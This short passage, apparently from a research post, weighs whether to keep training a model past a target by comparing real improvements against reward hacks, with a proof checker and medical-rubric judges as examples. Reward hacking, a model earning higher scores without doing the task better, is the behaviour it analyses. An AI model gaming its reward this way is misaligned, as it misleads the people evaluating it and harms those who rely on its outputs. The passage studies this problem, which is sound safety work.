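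Whether to continue training past a target depends on how much of the extra reward reflects real improvement. Suppose each response that reaches a higher score is either a real improvement, which does 1 unit of good, or a hack, which does 4 units of harm. Continuing is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in five of these responses are hacks. Training with a sound proof checker easily meets that condition. By the same standard, given the shares of wrong credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical rubrics, further training would do about as much harm as good with the strong judge and clearly more harm than good with the weak one.
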